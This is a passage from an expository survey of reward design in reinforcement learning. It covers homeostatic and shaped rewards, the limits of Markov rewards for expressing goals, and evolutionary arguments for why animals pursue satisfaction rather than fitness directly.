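The part in square brackets is potential-based shaping, which guides learning without changing how policies rank. The last term is a penalty at every step for whatever need is still unmet. This penalty determines which policy is best, as expected from the telescoping identity. An agent that received only the penalty would have the same best policy but a weaker signal to learn from, because for this animal a meal would change the penalty from 0.1 to 0, whereas the homeostatic reward for the meal is 1.

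By Wiewiora's result, the shaping part is equivalent to starting with an estimate of −D for each state, where D is the state's drive. A state would be worth −D if the drive stayed at D forever, because the discounted charges would add up to D. So if the agent can tell its internal states apart, homeostatic reward has the same effect on learning as assuming that every need will stay as it is until experience shows otherwise.

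### Partial success and competing needs

A yes-or-no goal gives all failures the same score. Suppose an animal lacks 4 units of food and 3 of water, and can reach either a patch with 2 units of food or a pool with 3 units of water. Neither choice meets both needs, so a goal of meeting both gives no reason to prefer one. Now suppose drive is the sum of the squared deficits, and reward is the drop in drive. The animal starts with a drive of 25. The food would lower it to 13, a reward of 12, and the water would lower it to 16, a reward of 9. The animal should choose the food, which relieves part of its larger deficit, even though the water would meet one need completely.

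A graded signal requires an exchange rate between needs, though. If drive were the unweighted sum of the deficits, the water would score higher, 3 to 2. Animals inherit their exchange rate, but a designer has to choose one and may choose badly.

A yes-or-no goal can also rank actions by their chance of success, as long as the agent can estimate it. A chess program, for example, can pick the move most likely to lead to checkmate. But the goal can't distinguish a narrow failure from a disaster, and it gives the agent no basis for choosing when no action can succeed or when the agent doesn't know which actions can.

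### Detours and dead ends

A graded signal can hinder learning when an animal's state has to get worse before it gets better. Suppose an animal is at a poor feeding site that keeps its drive at 2. A richer site three steps away would bring the drive to 0, but on the way it would rise to 3 and then 4. The rewards for the journey are −1, −1 and 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return is −1 − 0.9 + 3.24 = 1.34, compared with 0 for staying. The journey is worthwhile, but an animal that has never completed it knows only that the first step made things worse. If it turns back each time, it will never learn that the third step brings the drive to 0.

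The poor site is a *local optimum*, meaning that every small change makes things worse although something better exists further off. A reward that arrived only at the richer site would neither discourage nor encourage the first two steps. The guarantee for potential-based shaping doesn't help here because it covers only which policy is best, not how soon a learner will find it. If the potential is minus the straight-line distance to a goal behind a wall, the agent may spend a long time at the wall. To get away, an agent needs either something that makes it try actions that look bad, such as random exploration or a reward for novelty, or a model that lets it foresee the third step.

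### How fine does the grading have to be?

So far the signal could take any value and the agent could read it exactly, but a brain's signals have limited range and precision. The economists Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, ask what signal evolution should favour under these limits. Their agent is a hunter-gatherer choosing where to look for fruit. How much it finds depends on its choice and on luck. It then receives a level of "happiness", which in the model is a number between 0 and 1 used only to rank choices. The agent prefers the choice with the highest expected happiness, but it can't tell two choices apart if their expected happiness differs by less than a small threshold.

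Both limits matter. If the agent could detect any difference, every signal that rose with the amount of fruit would produce the right choice. If the signal had no upper or lower limit, evolution could make it so steep that even tiny differences in fruit became noticeable. Rayo and Becker prove that when both limits apply, the best signal is a single step, which is 1 if the harvest reaches a certain amount and 0 if it doesn't. As the agent's perception becomes sharper, that amount approaches the harvest the agent can expect from its best choice.

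A step can give a larger average difference between two similar options than a signal that rises evenly. Suppose one tree yields 10 fruits on average and another 9, and luck adds normally distributed variation with a standard deviation of 2. A signal that rises evenly from 0 at no fruit to 1 at 20 fruits averages 0.50 for the better tree and 0.45 for the other, a difference of 0.05. A step at 9.5 fruits gives 1 about 60 per cent of the time at the better tree and 40 per cent at the other, a difference of 0.20. The even signal gives a smaller difference because most of its range covers harvests that hardly ever occur. But the step has to be in the right place, since at 15 fruits the difference is only about 0.005.

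So the best signal in this model is itself yes-or-no. It can still grade choices because outcomes depend partly on luck, and a better choice passes the test more often. This result depends on some strong assumptions. If extreme happiness strains the body, the step becomes an S-shaped curve. The signal also rises more gradually if the agent knows things about its surroundings that evolution could not build into the signal. More importantly, the agent in the model already knows how likely each harvest is under each choice. It uses the signal to rank options, whereas the robot at the door needed its light to discover what worked.

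The threshold also has to change with conditions. In a rich season, when the two trees yield 20 and 19 fruits, both would pass a threshold of 9.5 almost every time, and the agent could no longer tell them apart. Rayo and Becker therefore derive a threshold that moves with the expected harvest. If good and bad conditions tend to persist, the best predictor in their simplest case is the previous harvest, so the agent is satisfied only when it does better than last time. If a drought affects everyone, neighbours' harvests help separate bad conditions from bad choices, so the threshold should depend on those too. Habituation and comparison with others are thus both ways to keep a coarse signal calibrated. Oddly, if an agent always makes the best choice, its satisfaction depends only on luck, and its average satisfaction is the same in rich times and poor.

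### Habituation and comparison as aids to learning

Habituation seems an odd property for a teaching signal. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* points out that repeating a reinforcer should, by definition, strengthen the behaviour that produces it, while repeating a stimulus to which an animal habituates should weaken the animal's response to it. In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) tested in simulation whether relative rewards could still help an agent learn.

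Like Singh and colleagues, they kept the agent's score separate from its learning signal. The score was the total of the task's own rewards, r. The agent learned from a weighted sum of three terms:

f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Q is the agent's current estimate of the value of the action it took, so the second term compares the reward with what the agent expected. The third term compares the reward with ρ, a fixed *aspiration level*. Dubey and colleagues tried 1,330 combinations of weights along with many aspiration levels, learning rates and amounts of random exploration. They averaged each agent's score over 100 small grid worlds with walls, where food was worth 1, poison −1 and ordinary squares 0.

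The table gives the average score of the best agent of each type. "Moved away" means that the agent landed on a random square whenever it reached the food.

| Grid world | Task reward only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7, agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| 7 × 7, agent moved away | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
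| 7 × 7, food relocates every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| 13 × 13, agent moved away | very low | very low | 103 | 130 |

A corridor of four squares, with food in the last, shows how comparing reward with an aspiration level helps. The agent starts with a value of 0 for every square, and its aspiration level is 0.95. An empty square gives no reward, so the agent receives a signal of −0.95 and the square's value drops below that of squares it hasn't visited. The agent therefore moves on and soon reaches the food. An agent that learns from the task reward alone gets 0 in every empty square, so it has no reason to prefer a new one and wanders until it finds the food by chance.

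A fixed aspiration level is a special case of potential-based shaping, so this mechanism is less novel than it may appear. Subtracting ρ from every reward is the same as giving all states the potential ρ/(1 − γ). In a task without an end, this subtraction can't change which policy is best, and by Wiewiora's result it is equivalent to starting with the estimate that every state is worth ρ/(1 − γ). For ρ = 0.9 and the discount factor of 0.99 that Dubey and colleagues used, that starting estimate is 90, while staying at the food forever is worth 100. The agent in effect starts by expecting nearly the best from every square and revises its estimates downwards. Dubey and colleagues report that comparison can't be reduced to such optimistic starting values. For a fixed aspiration level, the algebra implies that it can, so their finding presumably depends on which starting values they tried.

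The expectation term is different because it can change the goal. Once learning has settled, subtracting w₂Q has the same effect as dividing the discount factor by 1 + w₂ and rescaling the reward. With w₂ = 1, a discount factor of 0.99 works like one of 0.495, so distant rewards hardly count, but stored values stay small and are easy to unlearn. In the corridor, the value of the food square settles at 100 for the agent with only the task reward and at 1.04 for the agent with expectation and comparison. When the food moves to the other end, the task-reward agent stays where it is for a long time because of its inflated estimate.

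Comparison can go wrong when rewards are rare. In a version of the large grid, reaching the food sent the agent back to the start, where each visit gave a reward slightly below the agent's aspiration level. The value of the starting squares kept falling, and the agent began to avoid the food that led to them. From the square right next to the food, its learned route took three steps. Either adding the expectation term or lowering the aspiration level by 10 per cent halfway through prevented this. The aspiration level can also be too low. At −0.1, every empty square gives the agent a reward of 0.1, so it will most likely never find the food.

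These gains are relative to a weak baseline, an agent that explores only by occasionally acting at random. Dubey and colleagues also ran a simpler task with ten options, each with a noisy reward, and included a standard method that adds a bonus for options the agent has seldom tried. That method scored 4,876 over 5,000 choices, compared with 4,796 for an aspiration level that rose in stages, 4,649 for a fixed one and 4,384 for the task reward alone. When all ten options were nearly equally good, comparing rewards with an aspiration level brought no gain and only lowered the agent's own signal.

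In another version, the options' average payoffs drifted at every step. A fixed aspiration level did worse than none, scoring 30,880 against 32,220. The best strategy in the search raised the aspiration level a little after every choice and scored 34,609. That agent's own signal fell during the run, even though the agent collected more of what the designer wanted than any of the others.

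## Which goals can a single number express?

According to Sutton's reward hypothesis, we can think of any goal as maximising a sum of rewards. This works well for goals such as a full battery or a full stomach. A reward that depends only on the present door and the colour going onto it can't express "paint the two doors the same colour", but this is easy to fix by letting the reward also depend on the other door's colour. No reward can express "keep the average risk below this limit".

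### Five conditions

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a preference between prospects. A prospect assigns a probability to each possible history of everything the agent observed and did. They prove that a matching reward exists if and only if the preference meets five conditions. The reward depends only on the latest observation and action, and the discount factor may vary from step to step.

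| Condition | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good | A judge finds neither the just sentence nor the merciful one better, and doesn't find them equal |
| Transitivity | Whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | An animal picks food over water, water over shelter and shelter over food |
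| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is better | A gambler prefers a certain €3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of €4,000, but a 20 per cent chance of €4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of €3,000 |
| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B | Someone would like an extra euro but will accept no risk of death for it, however small |
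| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same experience before two futures multiplies the difference between them by a fixed factor | A painter wants the second door to match the first, whatever colour that was |

The judge isn't facing a tie, because a slight improvement to one of two equally good sentences would settle the choice, and for this judge it doesn't. The gambler's second choice is the same as the first, except that both options now carry an added 75 per cent chance of getting nothing. This is a version of the Allais paradox, named after the economist Maurice Allais, and real people often choose as the gambler does. Bowling and colleagues answer that people's behaviour is distinct from the goals they pursue, so irrational choices don't refute a theorem about rational goals. Their answer defends the theorem but leaves open whether a careful person may value certainty for its own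 sake.

The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility. By themselves they guarantee that every history has a utility, and that the agent prefers whichever prospect has the higher average utility. The change in utility at each step can then serve as the reward. Homeostatic reward has this form, with utility equal to minus the drive. But utility may depend on the entire history, so computing the reward could require a complete memory. The fifth condition removes that need. Researchers call a reward that depends only on the latest step a *Markov* reward.

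### Two doors of the same colour

Abel and colleagues (2021) studied which tasks a Markov reward can express when the environment and its states are fixed. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each kind, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express.

Their most instructive example has two states and two actions. In a version of it, a robot paints the left door and then the right door, each either red or blue. Any colour will do as long as the doors match, so the task is "take the same action in both states, whichever it is". The state is the door in front of the robot. Suppose that the designer tries these rewards:

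| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Left door | 3 | 1 |
| Right door | 2 | 5 |

Two red doors earn 5 and two blue doors earn 6, which makes 11 for the two acceptable policies together. Red then blue earns 8, and blue then red earns 3, which also makes 11. Other numbers won't help. The two acceptable policies between them collect each of the four rewards exactly once, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies beat both unacceptable ones, their total would have to be higher, and it never is. Discounting and repeated visits don't change this as long as the robot's actions have no effect on which states it visits, because each state then simply carries a fixed weight. (Abel and colleagues print the mirror image, in which the agent has to take a different action in each state.)

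How serious this is depends on what the reward has to do. "Paint both doors red" is easy to express, with 1 for red and 0 for blue. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that a Markov reward can make any single policy optimal if that policy always takes the same action in the same state. They still want the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best one, and the agent's behavior then depends on how the reward ranks the others.

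The goal "anything except two blue doors" is an intermediate case. If the three acceptable policies have the same return, the two-blue policy must have it too, because the returns for two red and two blue doors add up to the same total as the returns for the two mixed policies. But a reward of 1 for red and 0 for blue gives returns of 2, 1, 1 and 0, so every acceptable policy still has a higher return than the unacceptable one.

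Such failures also occur in randomly generated tasks. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward, and these became more common as the acceptable policies grew less alike. They provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will operate in may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward.

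### Adding a memory to the state

The painting robot needs to remember only the colour of the left door. The designer can split the state "right door" into "right door, left one red" and "right door, left one blue", then give a reward of 1 for painting the right door red in the first state or blue in the second, and 0 for everything else. Both matching policies then have a return of 1 and both mismatched ones a return of 0. The matching and mismatched policies no longer need equal total returns, because the colour of the left door determines which state comes next.

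Bowling and colleagues trace the original failure to the fifth condition. Red is the better choice for the right door if the left door is red, but the worse choice if the left door is blue. When the agent remembers the left door's color, choosing red after red is a different experience from choosing red after blue, so the two can receive different rewards.

Adding information to the state in this way is called state augmentation. In principle the state could include the whole history, and the fifth condition would then not be a problem. But the agent would never be in the same state twice, so it could learn little from repetition. A useful memory keeps only what affects the value of later actions.

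An animal's body contains memories of this kind. For the goal "drink when dry, stop when full", a reward that depends only on the outside event has just two values, one for drinking and one for not drinking. The animal then does best either to drink forever or never to drink, depending on which value is higher. The reward can express the goal if it also depends on the animal's water level, as the fall in drive does. If the animal lacks 2 units of water and its drive is the squared deficit, the first unit it drinks earns 3, the second earns 1 and the third earns −1, so the best policy is to drink two units and stop.

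The water level sums up every past drink and loss. For the goal to work, the animal's decisions must also take the level into account. If the animal couldn't sense it, the same drink at the same pool would earn 3 one time and −1 another, and the animal couldn't predict which.

### Carrying a running stock

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a general method in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* by adding a *stock* to the agent's state. The stock starts at a chosen value and, without discounting, goes up or down with whatever the agent collects. The goal is a function f of the final stock, and the agent maximises the average of f.

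Suppose each apple adds 1 to the stock, and f is minus the stock's distance from zero. The best policy is then to collect exactly three apples if the stock starts at −3 and two if it starts at −2, and one trained agent can do both. "Collect three apples" is awkward to express with an ordinary reward because the fourth apple looks just like the third.

For homeostatic regulation, the stock has one entry per need. Each entry starts at minus the deficit, food and water each raise their own entry, and f is minus the entries' overall distance from zero. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that an agent can pursue this goal by maximising an ordinary sum of rewards, where each reward is the increase in f from the latest food or drink. Since f is minus the drive, the reward is the fall in drive, as in Keramati and Gutkin's theory. Keramati and Gutkin had to design that reward, whereas here it follows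 from a general theorem once someone has chosen f. Ávila Pires and colleagues also suggest a version that counts only shortfalls, because an animal that has overeaten doesn't work to make itself hungry again.

With discounting, the method divides the stock by the discount factor after every step, so with a factor of 0.9, a deficit of 9 units grows to 10 if the agent collects nothing. In tasks that never end, the guarantees also require a limit on how steep f can get. The plain distance from zero meets this requirement, but the squared distance doesn't.

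### Averages and actual levels

A designer who gives an agent several needs has to decide how to combine them. Skalse and Abate consider an agent with several reward functions and a rule that ranks policies by their average returns on each. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum of those returns. This excludes rules that give one reward absolute priority, maximise the lowest return, count how many returns reach a threshold, or maximise one return subject to a minimum for another.

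This result doesn't rule out using drive as a reward, even though drive is a sum of squared deficits and not a weighted sum of food and water. The theorem keeps the states fixed and concerns only average returns. Drive depends on the actual levels in the body, and a reward can be any function of those levels once they are part of the state.

Averages can hide shortages. Consider the case where a coin toss at the start of an animal's life decides whether it will collect 10 units of food and no water or 10 units of water and no food. The animal's average intake is 5 units of each, which looks balanced, but it always dies of hunger or thirst.

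Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, show that the period over which a score applies can matter too. In their example, three workers share three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance. Harm rises most steeply at a dose of about 25 in one day and about 400 in a month. Leaving aside random variation, the most skilled worker receives 17.5 a day on the worst task, and the next most skilled would receive 28. The best schedule for any single day therefore always gives that task to the most skilled worker, who receives 525 over 30 days. An ordinary reward can include both the daily and monthly harms if the state includes the running total, but it generally can't include a third kind of harm, which is a curved function of the average over many months.

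### Risk limits and prohibitions

A cautious agent may prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists often model this by scoring the square root of the total reward, which gives 2.24 for the guaranteed reward and an average of 1.66 for the gamble. Skalse and Abate prove that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no Markov reward reproduces this kind of scoring across all conceivable trajectories. Whether the next gamble is worth taking depends on how much the agent already has. As before, the remedy is to include the running total in the state, so that each reward can be the increase in the square root.

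A limit on risk is harder to express as a single reward. Suppose that foraging today brings an animal 10 units of food but a 20 per cent chance that a predator will catch it, while hiding brings neither food nor risk. The animal wants as much food as possible with at most a 10 per cent chance of capture. Its best plan is to toss a coin and forage on heads, for an average of 5 units. If a single reward combines food with a penalty of w for capture, foraging is worth 10 − 0.2w and hiding is worth 0. The animal should always forage if w is below 50 and always hide if w is above 50. At exactly 50 every plan is equally good, so no penalty makes the coin toss the single best plan.

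The preference breaks independence. Hiding is better than foraging, because foraging exceeds the limit. But if we mix each option with an equal chance of hiding, the mixture that includes foraging stays within the limit and becomes the better option. Giving the agent a memory doesn't help, because the limit applies to an average over possible outcomes, and only one of them happens on any actual day. If the limit were on actual injuries, say no more than three wounds, a running count in the state would be enough.

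Similarly, a reward may be unable to express an absolute prohibition. Ávila Pires and colleagues consider a goal that accepts a plan only if the return is certain not to be negative, and treats all other plans as equally bad. They show that no reward expresses this goal, even with the stock in the state, because a one-in-a-million risk of a negative return must count the same as certain failure, which is impossible when plans are ranked by an average. Their method can still pursue the goal in undiscounted tasks of limited length, because it tracks the whole range of possible returns.

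The usual substitute is a large penalty. With a penalty of 1,000 for a violation, an agent that stands to gain 1 will accept any risk of violation below one in a thousand. In a finite environment where the agent can avoid violations altogether, a large enough penalty will make it do so, but how large depends on the environment. A penalty is also graded, so when every option carries some risk, the agent still has a reason to prefer smaller risks.

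Other prohibitions concern what the agent *could* do. "Always stay able to return to the start" doesn't require the agent to return, so the events of a safe journey don't show whether it obeyed. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal. If the designer knows the environment, she can penalise every state with no way back. But no single reward expresses the instruction in every environment, and an agent that learns by trial and error usually operates in an environment its designer doesn't fully know.

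### Is one number enough for many needs?

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, include the reward hypothesis among the field's three dogmas, although they admit that the word is too harsh for something its author proposed as a hypothesis. Their main worry is that reward may not capture every goal. They ask how one could measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale, and they doubt that every purpose involves such a comparison. They would keep reward, but they want researchers to know what it rules out and to consider other ways of stating goals, such as constraints and logical formulas.

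Hamidi and Deacon (2025) go further in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, arguing that evolution produces ways of life that have no common ranking. Grass isn't better or worse than a grasshopper, so completeness fails. They describe a single organism's needs as *minimal criteria*, which it has to meet together and has no reason to maximise. They concede that the reward hypothesis can accommodate many needs, since a drive function can combine them and the state can account for any weights that change with circumstances. They object to the form of the goal, because needs have lethal limits and a goal such as gathering food within a risk budget violates independence, as in the foraging example.

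The first argument doesn't apply to the goals of an individual animal, because no animal has to choose what kind of organism to be. The second is sound for limits on risk, but most bodily limits apply to actual levels. An animal dies when its temperature gets too high, whatever its average temperature. If the state includes these levels, a reward of 1 for each step on which all needs are within their limits, and 0 otherwise, expresses the goal of meeting them all together. Extra food then can't make up for a lack of water. So a single number can express minimal criteria as long as they don't restrict probabilities.

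Even when the states stay the same, several separate rewards can express goals that a single reward cannot. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) proves that several Markov rewards together can characterise any set of policies of the kind Abel and colleagues studied in 2021, apart from degenerate cases. Two rewards are enough for the painted doors. The first gives +1 for painting the left door red, −1 for painting the right door red, and 0 for painting either door blue. The second reverses the signs. Matching doors give a return of 0 on both rewards, while mismatched doors give +1 on one and −1 on the other. Requiring both returns to be non-negative therefore accepts exactly the matching pairs, without the robot needing any memory.

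However, like other yes-or-no goals, these criteria can't rank passing policies against each other, or failing ones. This is the main argument for a common currency. Mertens and colleagues note that when one policy is better for one objective and worse for another, the list of values doesn't determine which policy to prefer. They add a utility function, which turns the list into one number, and a decision about when to apply it. But a single number for comparing policies isn't necessarily a sum of rewards. For example, the lower of average food and average water can be used to compare any two policies, yet it has no equivalent reward.

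An agent could also choose without calculating a common score, by following a fixed order of priority or by letting separate learners compete over each action, as in Dulberg and colleagues' design. If the resulting preferences meet the five conditions, a single reward still describes them. This weakens some of the evidence that Hamidi and Deacon cite against a single reward, namely that individual dopamine neurons carry different signals and that Dulberg and colleagues' agents succeeded. Both findings concern how an agent learns and makes decisions, and each is compatible with overall preferences that a single reward could express.

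## Why do animals run on satisfaction instead of an explicit goal of reproducing?

Natural selection favours animals that leave more surviving offspring than their rivals. Yet animals spend most of their time seeking food, water, warmth and safety, and few if any besides humans seem to know that mating leads to offspring. Even people, who do know, care about food for its own sake. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, ask why a rational creature would value anything but offspring for its own sake.

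Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, show that an agent that fully understood how its world works would leave more descendants if reproducing were its only goal. If it also liked food for its own sake, it would sometimes eat a meal that wasn't worth the risk. An explanation of why animals have such likings therefore has to identify how they fall short of full understanding.

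### Offspring are too few to learn from

An animal that judged its choices by the resulting offspring would have very little data. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, makes this argument with a model of an animal that repeatedly chooses between two unfamiliar options. Each option yields varying amounts of food, and the animal doesn't know the odds. If the animal inherits a function that converts its rate of food intake into an expected rate of offspring, it can maximise its expected offspring with a simple rule that uses this function and involves no beliefs about probabilities. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, adds that, conversely, an animal whose rule does this well for all possible odds must choose as if it used the same function.

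An animal could learn little by counting its offspring. Suppose one foraging ground gives it a 10 per cent chance of a surviving offspring each season and another gives it 5 per cent. After ten seasons in each, the better ground will have produced more surviving offspring only about 48 per cent of the time. The two will be tied about 35 per cent of the time, and otherwise the worse ground will be ahead. Most animals don't live for twenty seasons anyway. But food arrives daily, so within weeks the animal can compare how much the two grounds provide. It only needs to know what each amount of food is worth in offspring, and the inherited function supplies this from its ancestors' experience.

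Even an animal with many offspring may not find out how many survive. A cod, for example, lays millions of eggs but doesn't stay with them.

Robson also explains why animals might inherit a scale of values instead of a list of correct choices. For 100 kinds of food, a list of which to prefer in each possible pair would need 4,950 entries, while a scale needs only 100 values and a rule for picking the higher one. Robson compares evolved tastes to the scores a chess program gives to pieces and positions because it can't search to the end of the game. A programmer can set these scores by estimating, from many completed games, how much each feature contributes to the chance of winning.

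Some animals can solve problems like the one in Robson's model. Robson cites a 1978 experiment in which great tits chose between two options with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some food early on to find out which option was better, and came within 5 per cent of the best possible total. This shows that such learning is feasible, but it doesn't test whether tastes evolved to support it. Vromen (2003) objects in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* that Robson's evolutionary scenarios leave out relevant ideas from other work on evolution, and that these ideas lead to a somewhat different picture of human behaviour.

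### Knowledge that an animal doesn't have

Samuelson and Swinkels consider an animal that makes only one choice, so it has no chance to learn from the outcome. It can accept or reject an option, such as food that is risky to get. It survives to reproduce with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects, but it receives only a noisy signal of each. It also has to use the same rule to turn both signals into estimates, even if one signal is more reliable. Success is worth 1 to the animal and failure 0, while accepting the option has a value of its own, y. If δ is the estimate of p minus the estimate of q, the animal accepts when

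y + δ > 0

An animal with y = 0 cares only about success. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that y = 0 is best only if p and q are equal on average when the animal judges them equal. Otherwise, the best y moves the animal's point of indifference to where the two choices are equally good on average.

In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the animal sees it exactly. q is always 1/3, but the animal's signal for q is pure noise, spread evenly from 0 to 1. When the animal's two estimates are equal, p averages 1/2, which is more than q, so accepting is the better choice. An animal that cares only about success succeeds 50 per cent of the time, one with the best y, which is 1/3, succeeds 52.5 per cent of the time, and one that knew q would succeed 55.6 per cent of the time.

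Better beliefs would help an animal more than a taste does, but they are harder to evolve. A mutation can make an animal like carrots slightly more, and selection will favour the change if it helps, however complicated the reason it helps. To build in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body, evolution would have to search a vastly larger space of possible brains. Samuelson and Swinkels note that basic grammar, of which people seem to have some innate knowledge, can be explained in a couple of dozen pages, whereas a summary of what we know about nutrition would run to thousands.

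The theory also implies that the strength of a taste should depend on the animal's errors in close cases, not just on how valuable a thing is. An animal that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it needs no separate taste for courtship. But if its judgement is almost worthless, the taste should override it. Suppose the true advantage of accepting averages 0.2 + bδ, where δ is the animal's estimate of that advantage and a small b means the estimate is nearly uninformative. The best y is then 0.2/b, which is 0.4 for b = 0.5 and 2 for b = 0.1. Since success itself is worth only 1, the second animal would accept whatever its estimate. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that blinking works like this. We can put it off for a few seconds, but the urge soon becomes too strong to resist, and we are unlikely to have good information that we should hold out longer.

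They use similar reasoning to explain why temptation depends on what is in front of us. A hunter may have good information about the dangers of a particular trip but little about whether he can safely skip a meal, since years of plenty don't rule out a famine. If he liked meat too much, he would go on too many dangerous hunts, but if he liked it too little, he would pass up meat he already has. He avoids both mistakes if he likes meat moderately and feels uncomfortable leaving available food uneaten. This would explain why cashews are easy to leave in the pantry but hard to resist on the table.

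Samuelson and Swinkels acknowledge that it is unrealistic to require the animal to use one rule for every signal, but they argue that any real animal's rules will still be coarse compared with the variety of situations it faces. Rayo and Robson avoid this assumption by modeling an animal that reasons perfectly but lacks some information. They prove that under certain conditions the right taste can fully make up for the missing information.

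Suppose an animal that forages for x hours has (s + t)x − x²/2 offspring, in arbitrary units. Here s stands for conditions that have been stable for many generations, such as how nourishing the local fruit is, and t stands for today's conditions. The animal can see t but not s, which it assumes is zero on average. If s is 3 and t is 2, the best choice is to forage for 5 hours, which yields 12.5. An animal that wants only offspring will maximise 2x − x²/2, forage for 2 hours and get 8. If it also enjoys foraging at 3 units per hour, it will maximise 2x − x²/2 + 3x and forage for 5 hours, as it would if it wanted only offspring and knew s.

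Rayo and Robson cite evidence that people like the smell of mates whose immune systems are compatible with their own. Compatibility affects the health of a couple's children, but nobody is born knowing this.

Even correct knowledge may not be enough to guide behaviour. Robson describes an experiment by Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues in which people drew cards from four decks, two of which lost money in the long run. Healthy people began to avoid the bad decks before they could explain why, and changes in their skin conductance suggested an unconscious emotional reaction to those decks. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, had no such reaction and kept choosing the bad decks even after they understood why those decks were bad. This is what we'd expect if people need an emotional signal as well as knowledge, but it doesn't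 prove that the missing reaction caused the bad choices, because brain damage can have several effects at once.

### Searching for the best reward

Singh and colleagues tested in simulation whether a reward that differs from fitness can produce fitter agents. The optimal reward function in their framework is

r* = the reward function r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the complete life history of an agent that learns from r in a randomly drawn environment, F(h) is the fitness of that life, and E means the average. The candidates include a fitness-based reward, which the agent receives only when fitness increases. The best candidate therefore does at least as well as this one and may do better.

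In the first experiment, the environment was a 6 × 6 grid divided into four rooms, with boxes in two of the four corners. A closed box always contained food. When the agent opened a box, it stayed half-open for one step, and the agent had to eat at once or it lost the food. An open box had a 10 per cent chance of closing at each step. Fitness was the number of times the agent ate during a life of 10,000 steps. The agent was satiated for one step after each meal and hungry the rest of the time. Singh and colleagues evaluated 54,000 reward functions, each of which assigned values to combinations of hunger and box states.

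| Agent's situation | Best reward found | Best fitness-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Just ate, other box closed | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box open, other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 |

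The best reward function rewarded the agent for opening a box, although this increased its fitness only if it also ate. It also gave a larger reward for eating when both boxes were open. Agents with this reward function ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close, which was slower in most layouts. Agents with some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time but ate less.

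The benefit should be clearest when a behaviour becomes useful only much later. In another version, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half. The best reward again favoured opening boxes, so by the time food appeared, the agents had learned where the boxes were and how to open them. Potential-based shaping would be less useful here because its influence fades with learning, possibly before there is any food.

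In the second experiment, a bird looked for worms in a grid with three dead-end corridors. Each time it ate a worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird could see a worm only when they were on the same square. It built a model of its world and used it to plan, but the model included only what the bird could currently observe, not where it had already looked. The candidate rewards combined eating with a novelty term, 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state.

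| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird that was rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. Its model wrongly predicted food where it had found some before, and it usually got stuck. Shaping wouldn't have helped, because the same plan would still have looked best. The novelty reward kept the bird searching even though its model was still wrong.

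This is direct evidence that a learner can score higher on a metric when it is rewarded for something else. It could also explain curiosity. But the advantage depends on the agent's limitations. Singh and colleagues accept that the fitness-based reward would be good enough for an agent with unlimited time, an unchanging environment, an adequate view of its state and a learning method guaranteed to find the best policy.

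They also chose the reward features by hand, guided partly by what they expected to work. They interpret the results to mean that the reward captures what all environments have in common and learning handles the rest, such as where the boxes are. The boxes experiment can't fully test this, because none of the candidate rewards could depend on the agent's location.

### Rewards that change from mother to child

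In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the reward stays the same throughout an agent's life, and the researchers define fitness. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2024) simulates a population whose rewards change over the generations, without an explicit measure of success. The creatures, called Ents, move around a three-dimensional world, eat plants, reproduce and die. They learn from a weighted sum of rewards for things such as eating, having offspring and picking up coins, which are useless and take time and energy to collect.

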